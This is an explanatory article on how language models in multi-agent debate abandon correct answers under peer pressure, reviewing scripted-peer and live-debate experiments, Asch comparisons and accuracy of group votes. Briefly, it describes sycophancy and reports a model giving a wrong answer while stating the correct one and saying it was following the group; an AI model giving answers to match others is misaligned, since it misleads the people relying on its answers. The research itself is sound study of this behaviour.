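# Conformity and answer flipping among language models in multi-agent debate

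## What happens when language models debate a question?

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again, for one or more rounds. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. The participants, called agents, may be different models or copies of the same one. Developers use debate to try to get better answers than a single model gives. Researchers also study it because agents often drop correct answers when the others contradict them, and the whole group can end up agreeing on a wrong answer.

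### The procedure

Du and colleagues (2023) introduced the form of debate that many later experiments copy in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes it step by step. In the starting round, each agent receives only the question and writes an answer with its reasoning. In the next round, each agent receives the question again, along with its own previous response and those of all the others (or summaries, if the responses are too long). Each agent is prompted to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", examine its own solution and theirs, and give an updated answer. All agents work from the previous round's responses, so none of them sees a revision until the round is over. After a fixed number of rounds (two in these experiments), a majority vote over the agents' last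 answers determines the group's answer.

Copies of the same language model have something to debate because the model's output varies from run to run. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 exam questions to five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the randomness setting at its minimum. The copies still disagreed on 1,048 questions.

A vote over those first answers would already cancel some errors. Discussion is also supposed to help an agent find its own mistake by reading another agent's sound derivation. Wynn and colleagues describe the common intuition that agents will challenge flawed reasoning and point out details that others overlooked. Researchers disagree about whether debate beats a plain vote, and Du and colleagues already found their own agents rather "agreeable".

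Debate also has an older meaning in AI research, in which models argue before a judge who can probe their arguments for hidden contradictions. This kind of debate is meant to help the judge supervise the models. The procedure of Du and colleagues has no judge, and every agent argues and votes.

### One question, two rounds

Suppose five agents have to calculate the average speed of a cyclist who rides to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 20 km/h. The answer is 24 km/h, because the slower leg takes longer. If the road is 60 km long, the cyclist takes two hours out and three hours back, covering 120 km in five hours. Agents 1 and 2 get this right. Agents 3 and 4 average the two speeds and answer 25. Agent 5 counts the distance only one way and answers 12.

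| Agent | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 25 (harmful) |
| 2 | 24 | 25 (harmful) | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 24 (beneficial) | 25 (harmful) |
| 5 | 12 | 25 (wrong to wrong) | 25 |

In round 1, agent 4 reads the calculation that includes the hours and corrects its answer from 25 to 24. Agent 2 switches from 24 to 25. Agent 5 rejects 12 because it is slower than either leg, and switches to 25. Three agents now answer 25 and two answer 24. In round 2, agents 1 and 4 each see three agents answering 25 and only one other answering 24, and both switch to 25.

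A flip is any change of answer between rounds, whatever its cause. It is harmful if it goes from a correct answer to a wrong one, and beneficial if it goes from a wrong answer to a correct one. This debate had three harmful flips, one beneficial flip and one flip from one wrong answer to another. A vote on the first answers would have been a tie between 24 and 25, but the final vote was five to zero for 25.

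Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, measure the outcome for the whole group using "disagreement collapse". A debate collapses when the agents disagree at the start, at least one of them is correct, and they do not all end on the correct answer. This measure is harsh, since a debate that ends with four agents right and one wrong also counts as collapsed.

### Measuring the influence of peers

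Conformity is narrower than flipping. An agent conforms when it adopts an answer because its peers gave it, not when it would have changed its answer anyway. Estimating how often it would have changed its answer anyway requires a reflection control, in which the experimenter asks the same agent to reconsider the same first answer without seeing anyone else's.

An agent's peers can be live or scripted. Live peers are models answering for themselves, as in the cyclist example. This is realistic, but it makes causes hard to separate, because wrong majorities tend to form on hard questions, where an agent is likely to waver anyway. Scripted peers avoid this problem because the experimenter writes their messages and so decides how many there are, whether they agree and whether they are right. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity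 Frontier*, let each model answer alone and then told it that several peer models had all given a different answer. On multiple-choice questions, a fixed formula chose the peers' wrong answer. However, scripted peers never reply, and an option picked by a formula may be less tempting than a mistake a real model would make.

Hussain and Nielbo score models on two rates. Resistance is the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps when peers assert a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when peers assert the right one. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly on its own. If peers then assert wrong answers to those 70 and it keeps 56 of its own, its resistance is 80%. If they assert the right answers to the other 30 and it adopts 18, its receptivity is 60%. A model can reach 100% resistance by never changing its answer, but its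 receptivity is then 0%, and always copying its peers has the opposite result.

Resistance also doesn't show what replaced the correct answers a model gave up. The model in the example gave up 14, but it may not have adopted the peers' answer every time. Hussain and Nielbo found that models gave a third answer or abstained in 2–9% of cases. They define "conformity" as the share of initially correct answers that the model swaps for the peers' answer. This is looser than the definition above because it has no reflection control.

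### Where the experiments come from

The template for studying conformity is a seventy-year-old experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. He seated seven to nine college students in a classroom and had them say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line in length. All but one were accomplices, who gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The real subject sat near the end of the row and answered after hearing most of them. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that the 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, whereas people judging these lines alone err less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the subjects never went along with the majority, and a few did so nearly every time.

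Subjects erred 3.6% of the time with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, and larger majorities, up to fifteen, added little. Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. A single partner who gave the true answer cut errors by three quarters. Even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority reduced them to 9%, so part of the effect came from dissent itself.

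The basic result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. But people often retell the result one-sidedly. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that about two thirds of the responses on the critical trials were independent.

Some of the subjects who yielded told Asch they had concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others said they had not wanted to spoil his results. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) turned this difference into a distinction that the field still uses. Normative influence is influence to meet the expectations of others or of oneself, and informational influence is influence to accept what others say as evidence about reality. A person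 under purely normative influence can give an answer without believing it. Deutsch and Gerard compare informational influence to the way people treat a measuring instrument, and the comparison roughly holds. If a trusted instrument contradicted your eye about which of two lines was longer, you might well change your answer because you believed the reading.

The experimenters tested the distinction by changing the social setting but keeping the lines the same. Subjects who sat face to face with three accomplices made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction over two series of trials. Other subjects, who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, were more or less anonymous and averaged 5.92. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, the average among anonymous subjects rose to 12.47. Seven of those fifteen subjects mentioned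 a feeling of obligation to the others. When face-to-face subjects wrote down and signed their own judgements beforehand, their average fell to 2.52.

So pressure to fit in clearly mattered. But the anonymous subjects still made more errors than people judging alone, which Deutsch and Gerard put down to informational influence. (Their anonymity was leaky. Several subjects had not grasped that nobody could identify them, so some normative pressure probably remained.)

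The distinction between informational and normative conformity needs care when applied to language models. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had models vote on a question with no correct answer, whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference and then quoted peers who preferred the other fruit. Four of six models followed the peers more often when they were told that the ballot would carry their names than when it was anonymous. Deutsch and Gerard found the same pattern in people, but it does not establish that the models want approval, since a model trained on human writing may only be reproducing how people vote when others are watching. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, are more cautious. They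 label a shift informational if it goes toward a word the model often chooses unprompted, and closer to normative if it goes toward a word the model never produced in a hundred tries. They state that these labels do not imply felt social pressure.

### Peers and users

Yielding to peers resembles sycophancy, a better-known fault in which a model aligns its answer with what a user believes even when the user is wrong. Researchers usually trace sycophancy to training on human feedback, which can reward a model for agreeing with people. In a debate, the pressure comes from another agent, which may be a copy of the same model, rather than from a user the model is there to serve. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between pressure from other agents and pressure from a principal, the party an agent works for.

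Others think the line between yielding to users and yielding to peers is artificial. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that five agreeing agents are not different in kind from one authoritative user to the model's attention mechanism, and that one underlying factor may govern both behaviours. The source does affect how strongly models react. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, attributed answers to friends, human experts or other language models, and the four models they tested yielded significantly more to the experts, including when the experts were wrong. A single mechanism that weighs sources differently could produce this result, so it doesn't settle the argument, but it does mean that the rate at which models yield to users can't be used as a measure of how often they yield to peers.

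A model that yields to a user is not always being sycophantic. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled each model's answer to a question 50 or 100 times and then had a user suggest a new, wrong option. On economics questions, the seven models switched in an average of 10.1% of cases when all their samples had agreed and 37.6% when the samples had varied. Guo and colleagues count only the first figure as pure sycophancy and attribute the extra switching in the second to uncertainty. An uncertain agent in a debate could yield to its peers for the same reason.

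The debate prompt also makes answer changes harder to interpret. It shows a model its peers' answers and asks for an updated answer, so the model may change its answer partly because the request seems to call for a change.

### What a flip leaves open

Asch could measure conformity almost directly from his subjects' errors, because people answering alone hardly ever made any. Debates between language models have no comparable baseline. Agent 2 in the cyclist example looks like it conformed, but it might have changed its answer from 24 on a second try without seeing its peers' answers.

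Hao and colleagues measured how often that happens. They took 1,040 of the questions on which their five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent answered again from the same first answer under three separate conditions. The answer changed in 37.0% of pairs when the agent saw nothing from its peers, 46.9% when it saw their answers, and 50.6% when it saw their answers and reasoning. Most of the changes would therefore have happened without peers. The rate of change without peers ranges from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus on the same benchmark. It also depends on how the instruction is worded. On a set of hard science questions, 8.8% of answers changed after a neutral instruction to answer again, and 16.7% after an explicit instruction to reconsider.

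The 9.9-point difference between 46.9% and 37.0% understates the effect of peers' answers, because some agents changed their answers in only one of the two conditions. In 1,094 pairs, the agent changed its answer only when it saw the peers' answers, and in 581 it changed only when it did not see them. A supportive peer may have kept the agent from changing in some of those 581 pairs, and some are surely due to chance. Hao and colleagues therefore count as strict conformity only the cases in which an agent kept its answer in the reflection control but switched to one of the peers' answers after seeing them. This happened in 960 of the 3,277 pairs in which the agent had kept its answer in the control, or 29.3%. Even this figure contains some noise, since an agent that kept its answer in one control run might have changed it in another.

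To account for chance, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou ask a model the same question a hundred times without peers and a hundred times with scripted peers, each time in a fresh chat, and compare the two distributions of answers. Because no trial contains an earlier answer to reconsider, the comparison also excludes answer changes caused by asking the model twice.

Even when an agent did conform, the change may have helped. Of the 960 cases of conformity that Hao and colleagues found, 349 were beneficial, 295 were harmful, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Among the changes that agents made without seeing any peers, 452 were harmful.

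## How often do scripted majorities make models give up correct answers?

Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, against four scripted peers that agreed on a wrong answer. On average, the models swapped 22.8% of their correct answers for the peers' answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They swapped 54.8% on GPQA, which has hard multiple-choice science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for short answers to factual questions and offers no options.

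Experimenters at Aarhus University took each question that a model had answered correctly alone and sent the same prompt again, adding a few lines in which four other AI assistants all gave the same wrong answer in words such as "I believe it is A." The prompt did not include the model's own earlier answer. The experimenters set randomness to zero, switched off any thinking mode and, on multiple-choice questions, accepted only a letter as a reply. They also tried a single wrong peer, and a group of four in which one peer gave the correct answer. The table gives the share of correct answers that models swapped for the wrong one.

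| Peers in the prompt | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one correct | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

A single wrong peer had between half and two thirds of the effect of four wrong peers. In Asch's experiments on people, a lone opponent had almost no effect, and three had nearly the full effect.

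The correct dissenter helped, but it both removed a wrong voice and put the right answer in the prompt. Hussain and Nielbo therefore tried a dissenter who gave a wrong answer different from the majority's. On MMLU, this reduced the loss of correct answers by only 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error, and 14 of the 23 models yielded more. So the correct dissenter helped mostly by showing models the right answer, not by breaking the unanimity. In Asch's experiment, by contrast, even a wrong dissenter helped a good deal.

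The models' new answers make it unlikely that extra text alone unsettled them, although the experiment has no run in which harmless filler replaces the peers. On a four-option question, a model that dropped its correct answer and picked another at random would choose the peers' option about one time in three. When models dropped correct answers, they switched to the peers' option 83.6% of the time on MMLU and 89.4% on GPQA. On SimpleQA, where the model could have written anything, 87.9% of the new answers matched the peers' answer exactly.

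The rates varied widely between models. On MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat adopted the peers' answer in only 1.8% of cases, whereas DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat did so in 83.7%. Four models with rates above 50% pull the mean above the median of 18.8%. A model's steadiness also varied between benchmarks. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat was the steadiest model on both multiple-choice sets but gave up 63.0% of its correct answers on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figures rest on fewer questions because the models answered only 9.4% correctly, or roughly 400 per model.

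### Accuracy predicts yielding better than size does

Models yielded more often in subjects where they were less accurate. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the correlation between the models' average accuracy and their average rate of yielding was −0.92, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. The correlation across individual models was weaker, at −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA. Model size, measured by the number of parameters used for each word written, had almost no correlation with yielding (0.01 on MMLU).

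Hussain and Nielbo think the deciding factor is whether a model can check the answer itself. Some of the SimpleQA results fit this. Models gave up 77.5% of their correct answers when the answer was a number, which is hard to verify from memory, and 59.8% when it was a person's name. Accuracy also no longer predicts much about how often a model gives up correct answers on SimpleQA, where knowing many facts doesn't help it check any particular one.

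Lucky guesses explain part of the pattern. A model that knows 16% of the answers on GPQA and guesses the rest among four options would get another 21% right by chance and score 37%, about the average in this experiment. More than half of its correct answers would then be guesses, and dropping a guess when four others disagree is hardly a failure. On MMLU, where the models were far more accurate, the same calculation implies that about 12% of correct answers were guesses.

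To remove likely guesses, the experimenters kept only answers that a model had also kept when one wrong peer disagreed. Four wrong peers overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, compared with 73.4% and 84.0% of the answers that had failed the filter. The link between a model's accuracy and how often it yielded barely changed. But the filter also removes answers that a model knew but gave up at the first contradiction, which an estimate of conformity should count. For answers a model knows, the rate on MMLU is probably between 14.7% and 22.8%.

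Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, had already found the same pattern in smaller models. The model answered last in a scripted dialogue with up to ten participants, after all the others had given the same wrong answer. Llama-3-8B tended to yield less in the MMLU subjects where it was more accurate (correlation −0.78). They also measured confidence directly, as the probability a model assigned to its chosen option when it answered alone. Confidence was clearly higher on questions where the model never followed the group than on those where it followed at least once. Guo and colleagues similarly found that users' wrong suggestions mostly swayed models that were already uncertain.

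### BenchForm and the peers' track record

The claim that size doesn't matter conflicts with an earlier result. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) built BenchForm, a test of 3,299 multiple-choice questions from a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and found that larger models were more independent. When six peers gave the same wrong answer, Qwen2 lost 95.3% of its correct answers at 7 billion parameters and 28.9% at 72 billion. For Llama 3, the loss fell from 61.1% at 8 billion to 14.7% at 70 billion.

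The two results are compatible if size matters only because larger models can usually solve more questions. This is nearly always true within one family, where models are trained in much the same way. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 models from three families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Size had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the number of questions a model could solve, but only −0.47 with conformity, which was not statistically significant. The Aarhus pool mixes 19 families released between 2023 and 2026 and contains nothing below 14 billion parameters, so size is a poor guide to how many questions its models can solve.

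BenchForm also varies the history between the model and its peers. The model first answers alone, and the experimenters then run four other procedures:

- In Correct Guidance, six peers give the right answer before the model replies.
- In Wrong Guidance, the six peers give the same wrong answer.
- In Trust, the peers answer several earlier questions correctly and then agree on a wrong answer.
- In Doubt, the peers answer the earlier questions wrongly and then agree on the right answer.

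For the largest model in each of five series, these are the shares of initially correct answers that became wrong:

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

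The average for Wrong Guidance is close to the Aarhus figure for MMLU. Four of the five models were easier to mislead when the majority had been right in earlier rounds. For Llama 3 70B, the loss grew from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five. It's hard to call this irrational, since people also give more weight to someone who has just been right five times.

Weng and colleagues call all three columns conformity rates, but the name doesn't fit the last one, Doubt. In Doubt the peers end up giving the right answer, so a model that gets the question wrong has moved away from them. The highest losses in BenchForm therefore come from models distrusting their peers, or perhaps from models being confused by the run of wrong answers in the prompt. The 47.2% is not evidence that models follow the crowd.

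### How much is due to the peers' agreement

Under Wrong Guidance, a model's accuracy could fall because of the majority or because the setting is strange. Zhu and colleagues tested this by having the scripted participants give various wrong answers instead of the same one. As more participants joined and the dialogue grew longer, Llama-3-8B's accuracy hardly changed when their answers varied but dropped sharply when they all agreed.

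Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, used a setup closer to a real debate. They left the model's first answer in the chat, showed it six peers' answers and asked it to answer again. In one condition, all six peers said only that they were unsure. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters still changed 25.3% of their answers, which gives an idea of how often models change an answer just because they are asked again.

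When the six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models gave up 62.9% of their correct answers. They gave up 15.6% when three peers backed the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. The average combines two quite different kinds of model:

| Model | Lost to split peers | Lost to unanimous wrong peers | Any change when all peers were unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 7.4% |
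| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 44.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B rarely changed its answer unless the peers agreed with each other, in which case it almost always adopted their answer. Mistral-7B changed its answers whatever the peers did. A test with only a unanimous wrong majority would have made both models look conformist.

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with split peers, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful flips by 47.3 points, while unanimous correct peers raised beneficial flips by only 18.8. Small models may well be easier to mislead, but this experiment doesn't establish it. As Qu and colleagues acknowledge, the questions a model gets wrong are harder to begin with. The split baseline also favors the right answer, which has three votes while no wrong answer has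 more than one, so moving to six wrong votes is a bigger change than moving to six correct ones. The Aarhus figures point the other way on MMLU, where correct peers got models to fix 59.1% of their wrong answers.

### Comparisons with people

Several experimenters compare models with Asch's human subjects, whose error rate was 36.8%, or 32% in an earlier report of his. Models do rather well by that measure. Soffer and colleagues tested 12 models on nine tasks, which ranged from science exams to a version of Asch's lines drawn in text characters. Each model faced seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. On questions they had solved alone, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time on average.

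Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer picked the right line only 48% of the time when nobody else had answered. Five of the 12 models exceeded Asch's 32% on this task, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Asch's subjects almost never misjudged the lines when alone, so a small model that often does is not comparable to them, even on the trials it happened to get right.

Models differ more clearly from people in how they respond to an ally. In Asch's earlier report, a single ally who gave the right answer cut people's errors from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues found no such drop in models, which averaged 13.3% without an ally and 14.1% with one. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters yielded slightly less with an ally, but five of the smaller ones yielded more. The two smallest models seem to have followed the majority, since their rate went from 27.8% with no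 ally to 25.2% with two and 3.5% with four, when correct peers outnumbered wrong ones. The correct dissenter in the Aarhus study was more effective, perhaps because it was one of four voices rather than one of seven, and because the study included no very small models.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, followed Asch more closely by using pictures. They showed 12 open vision models a reference line, colour or box of dots and asked which of two others matched it. They used only images on which the model, answering alone, put all its probability on the right option. Then they added wrong answers from up to ten other participants. In people, conformity levels off after three or four opponents, but most of these models conformed more as the group grew, and some ended up wrong nearly every time. In Qwen2.5 32B, the model they examined most closely,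 the effect shrank markedly when a fifth of the participants answered correctly and almost disappeared when half did.

The same experiment complicates the finding about confidence. Yielding rose steeply as the two colours became harder to tell apart, but how strongly a model favoured the right option when answering alone made no consistent difference. This may be because the selection of images had already excluded every case in which a model was really unsure. Zhu and colleagues did not select their questions this way, so their result is the better guide to a debate, where agents are often unsure.

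Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, got almost the opposite result with a text version of the line task. Three open models, the largest being OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, faced five scripted peers who agreed on a wrong line. When the prompt presented this as a routine group task, none of the models conformed. When the prompt called it a replication of the Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3% of the critical trials, while the two Llama models still did not. Its replies included the correct line, followed by a statement that it was following the group. With invented symbols in place of lines, the rate under the Asch label fell to 39.2%.

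Most likely, gpt-oss-120B was giving the result that the famous experiment is known for. Bose tested only prompts that named the experiment, so it's unclear whether a model would do the same if the prompt only hinted at it. Other studies' prompts do contain hints. Zhu and colleagues told models that they were participants in an experiment, and Soffer and colleagues described their line task as a study of visual perception. The Aarhus prompt mentions only other AI assistants that answered the question, so its figures are less vulnerable to this problem.

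On tasks that models find trivial when alone, the rate at which they give up correct answers ranges from zero to nearly 100% depending on the model, the format and the wording, so there is no single model rate to compare with Asch's 36.8%.

### Current commercial models

Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized open models, some several years old. GPT-4o, the strongest commercial model in BenchForm, dates from 2024. The Aarhus pool includes a few open models from 2026. One of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gave up 3.4% of its correct answers on MMLU, 23.9% on GPQA and 43.8% on SimpleQA. These rates are well below the pool's averages but still high on the two harder sets.

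Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six much stronger models in October 2026: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. The models had to choose a word to fill a blank in a sentence. In one example, the blank described the "destruction of the rainforest" that went ahead despite protests, and GPT-6 Luna's most frequent word was "relentless". The scripted participants all chose the word in a given pair that the model had picked less often on its own.

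All six models shifted toward the group's choice, but the size of the shift depended on the word. With ten participants, the share of trials in which the models chose the group's word rose by 49 percentage points for words they often used themselves. For words they had never used, the rise was 30 points if the word meant nearly the same as their favourite, 24 if it shared only some of the meaning, and zero if the meaning was largely different. For words the models already used, the shift ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten added little to the shift.

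Filling a blank with a less common word isn't an error like answering 25 km/h for the cyclist, so these results don't show how often frontier models give up correct answers. They do fit the pattern from Aarhus, where a strong model keeps its answer if it finds the group's plainly unsuitable and switches easily if the group's looks acceptable. Such a model would probably resist nearly every time on an ordinary exam question, but wrong answers also look acceptable to it on questions it barely knows how to answer.

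### What scripted peers can and cannot show

Soffer and colleagues defend scripted peers on the grounds that a model only receives text, so a scripted answer looks the same in the prompt as a live one. This is right for a single response. Scripting also lets researchers control what the peers say, which is why they can attribute the difference in results between one wrong peer and four to the peers.

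A scripted experiment doesn't measure how often such a majority would arise in a real debate. Suppose an agent with the right answer faces four peers who all give the same wrong answer on 3% of an exam's questions. At a reversal rate of 22.8%, it would give up correct answers on about 0.7% of the questions. The real loss could be larger, because wrong majorities form mostly on hard questions, where models also yield more often. It could be smaller if the agent persuades some of its peers before they all agree, which can't happen when their answers are scripted.

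The prompts also leave out most of what a debate contains. Scripted peers usually give only an answer, while live ones give a page of reasoning. Except in the experiment by Qu and colleagues, the model doesn't see its own earlier answer either, so strictly speaking it is answering afresh with other answers in view rather than abandoning a position. In a debate it would see its own derivation, which might make it less likely to switch, although Llama-3.1-8B could see its first answers and still gave up 79.6% of the correct ones.

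A model also can't detect that the four assistants are following a script. If they were independent and about as accurate as the model, their agreement on another answer would usually mean that the model was wrong. Switching can therefore be a reasonable judgement, even though it always produces a wrong answer in these experiments.

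## Does live debate lose more correct answers than it gains?

Wynn and colleagues compared groups' majority votes before and after two rounds of live debate, and found that the vote was less accurate afterwards in 21 of 30 comparisons. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested each group five times on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about everyday life. It fell in seven groups on MMLU and in four on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

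Having more strong agents than weak ones did not prevent the losses. The table gives the percentage of correct votes before and after debate for the groups with two stronger agents and one weaker one.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
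| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

Most of the standard errors are between one and four points, so the small changes in the GPT-4o-mini groups could easily be chance. The drops of seven or eight points in the last row are less likely to be. The weak member can't be the whole cause, because three copies of Llama-3.1-8B also lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points on each benchmark.

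Individual agents followed the same trend. They switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and they gave up correct answers more often in the second round than in the first. But Wynn and colleagues had no reflection control, so their figures combine the influence of peers with changes the models would have made if simply asked again.

### Debate compared with revising alone

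Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, added that control. They built teams of ten copies of one model, and each agent answered a question, then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, each agent saw its own previous answer and the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. They also tried showing agents reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt alone makes answers worse.

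The questions came from GSM-Hard, which has maths problems with awkwardly large numbers, and from the harder technical subjects of MMLU. The table gives the accuracy of the team's final vote.

| Model and test | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
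| Qwen2.5-7B, hard MMLU | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard MMLU | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard MMLU | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate scored lower than self-correction in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used two to three times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Without self-correction as a control, debate would have looked successful in several of these comparisons. For example, a single Qwen agent answering once got 25.6% of the GSM-Hard questions right. Accuracy was 33 points higher with debate and 35 points higher with self-correction.

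Ministral's result on GSM-Hard is the most extreme in the experiment. In the last round of debate, its agents abandoned 70.0% of their correct answers and fixed only 10.7% of their wrong ones. Of the questions that self-correction solved and debate did not, 56% had a correct majority before any discussion.

Most of the 70% is probably not conformity. Only 26.5% of the agents gave the answer that was most common among their peers, and agreement within the teams was lower under debate (42.3%) than under self-correction (55.2%), whereas conformity should have raised it. Ministral also did much worse when shown reasoning about unrelated problems, so much of the damage seems to come from having other agents' long calculations in the prompt. Unreadable answers made up less than 1% of the output on this test, so they were not the cause.

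The other losses were much smaller, between 6.9% and 21.4% of correct answers. The lowest rate was Qwen2.5-7B's on GSM-Hard, and the model gave up almost as many correct answers (6.2%) when it revised alone. In a smaller trial with Qwen2.5-32B, the agents gave up no correct answers in the last round of debate, but their vote was right only 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.0% for self-correction. By then 96.5% of the agents agreed with each other. At least one agent had the right answer on 59.9% of questions, compared with 70.0% when they worked separately. Debate can therefore reduce accuracy without causing harmful flips if agents settle on an answer before any of them has found the right one.

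### The same agent under three conditions

After the first revision, a debating team and a self-correcting team have different histories, which complicates comparisons between them. Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each agent with itself under three conditions (no peers, peers' answers, and peers' answers with reasoning). Each condition was a separate call to the model, starting from the same first answer. No call included another's output, so a change of mind in one condition could not carry over to another.

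They then sorted the pairs by checking the calls in order of exposure to peers, from least to most. An agent that changed its answer without seeing its peers' responses went into the group "changed alone", whatever it did in the other calls. If an agent kept its answer in that call but switched to a peer's answer after seeing only answers, they classed the change as strict conformity. If it kept its answer in both of those calls but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning, Hao and colleagues attributed the change to the reasoning.

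| What the agent did | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Adopted a peer's answer after seeing answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after reading reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 | – | – | – |
| Never changed | 1,687 | – | – | – |

The 37% of agents that changed alone and the 29.3% rate of strict conformity have different bases, so they should not be added together. Of the 2,436 changes that agents made after seeing their peers' answers, 55% came from agents that had also changed alone, though not always to the same answer. The sorting counts these agents as unstable, so the 29.3% leaves them out even though some may also have followed their peers.

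Discussion made the average agent more accurate. On the disputed questions, 36.9% of first answers were correct. This rose to 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone, 44.5% when they saw their peers' answers, and 45.9% when they also saw the reasoning.

Debate did not, however, make the group's vote more accurate than having agents reconsider alone. Over all 4,900 questions, including those on which the agents agreed from the start, the vote was right 76.22% of the time on first answers and 77.35% after agents reconsidered alone. It was right 77.18% of the time after they saw only their peers' answers, and 77.35% after full debate, in which they also read their peers' reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, full debate corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens (7,019 per question instead of 4,469).

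Debate can make agents more accurate without improving the vote, because the vote only changes when the majority does. Suppose three of five agents have the right answer and debate persuades the other two. The vote was already right, so it doesn't change. On another question with the same initial split, debate persuades one of the three correct agents to switch to the wrong answer, and the vote becomes wrong. Across the two questions, the number of correct individual answers rises from six to seven, but the number of correct votes falls from two to one.

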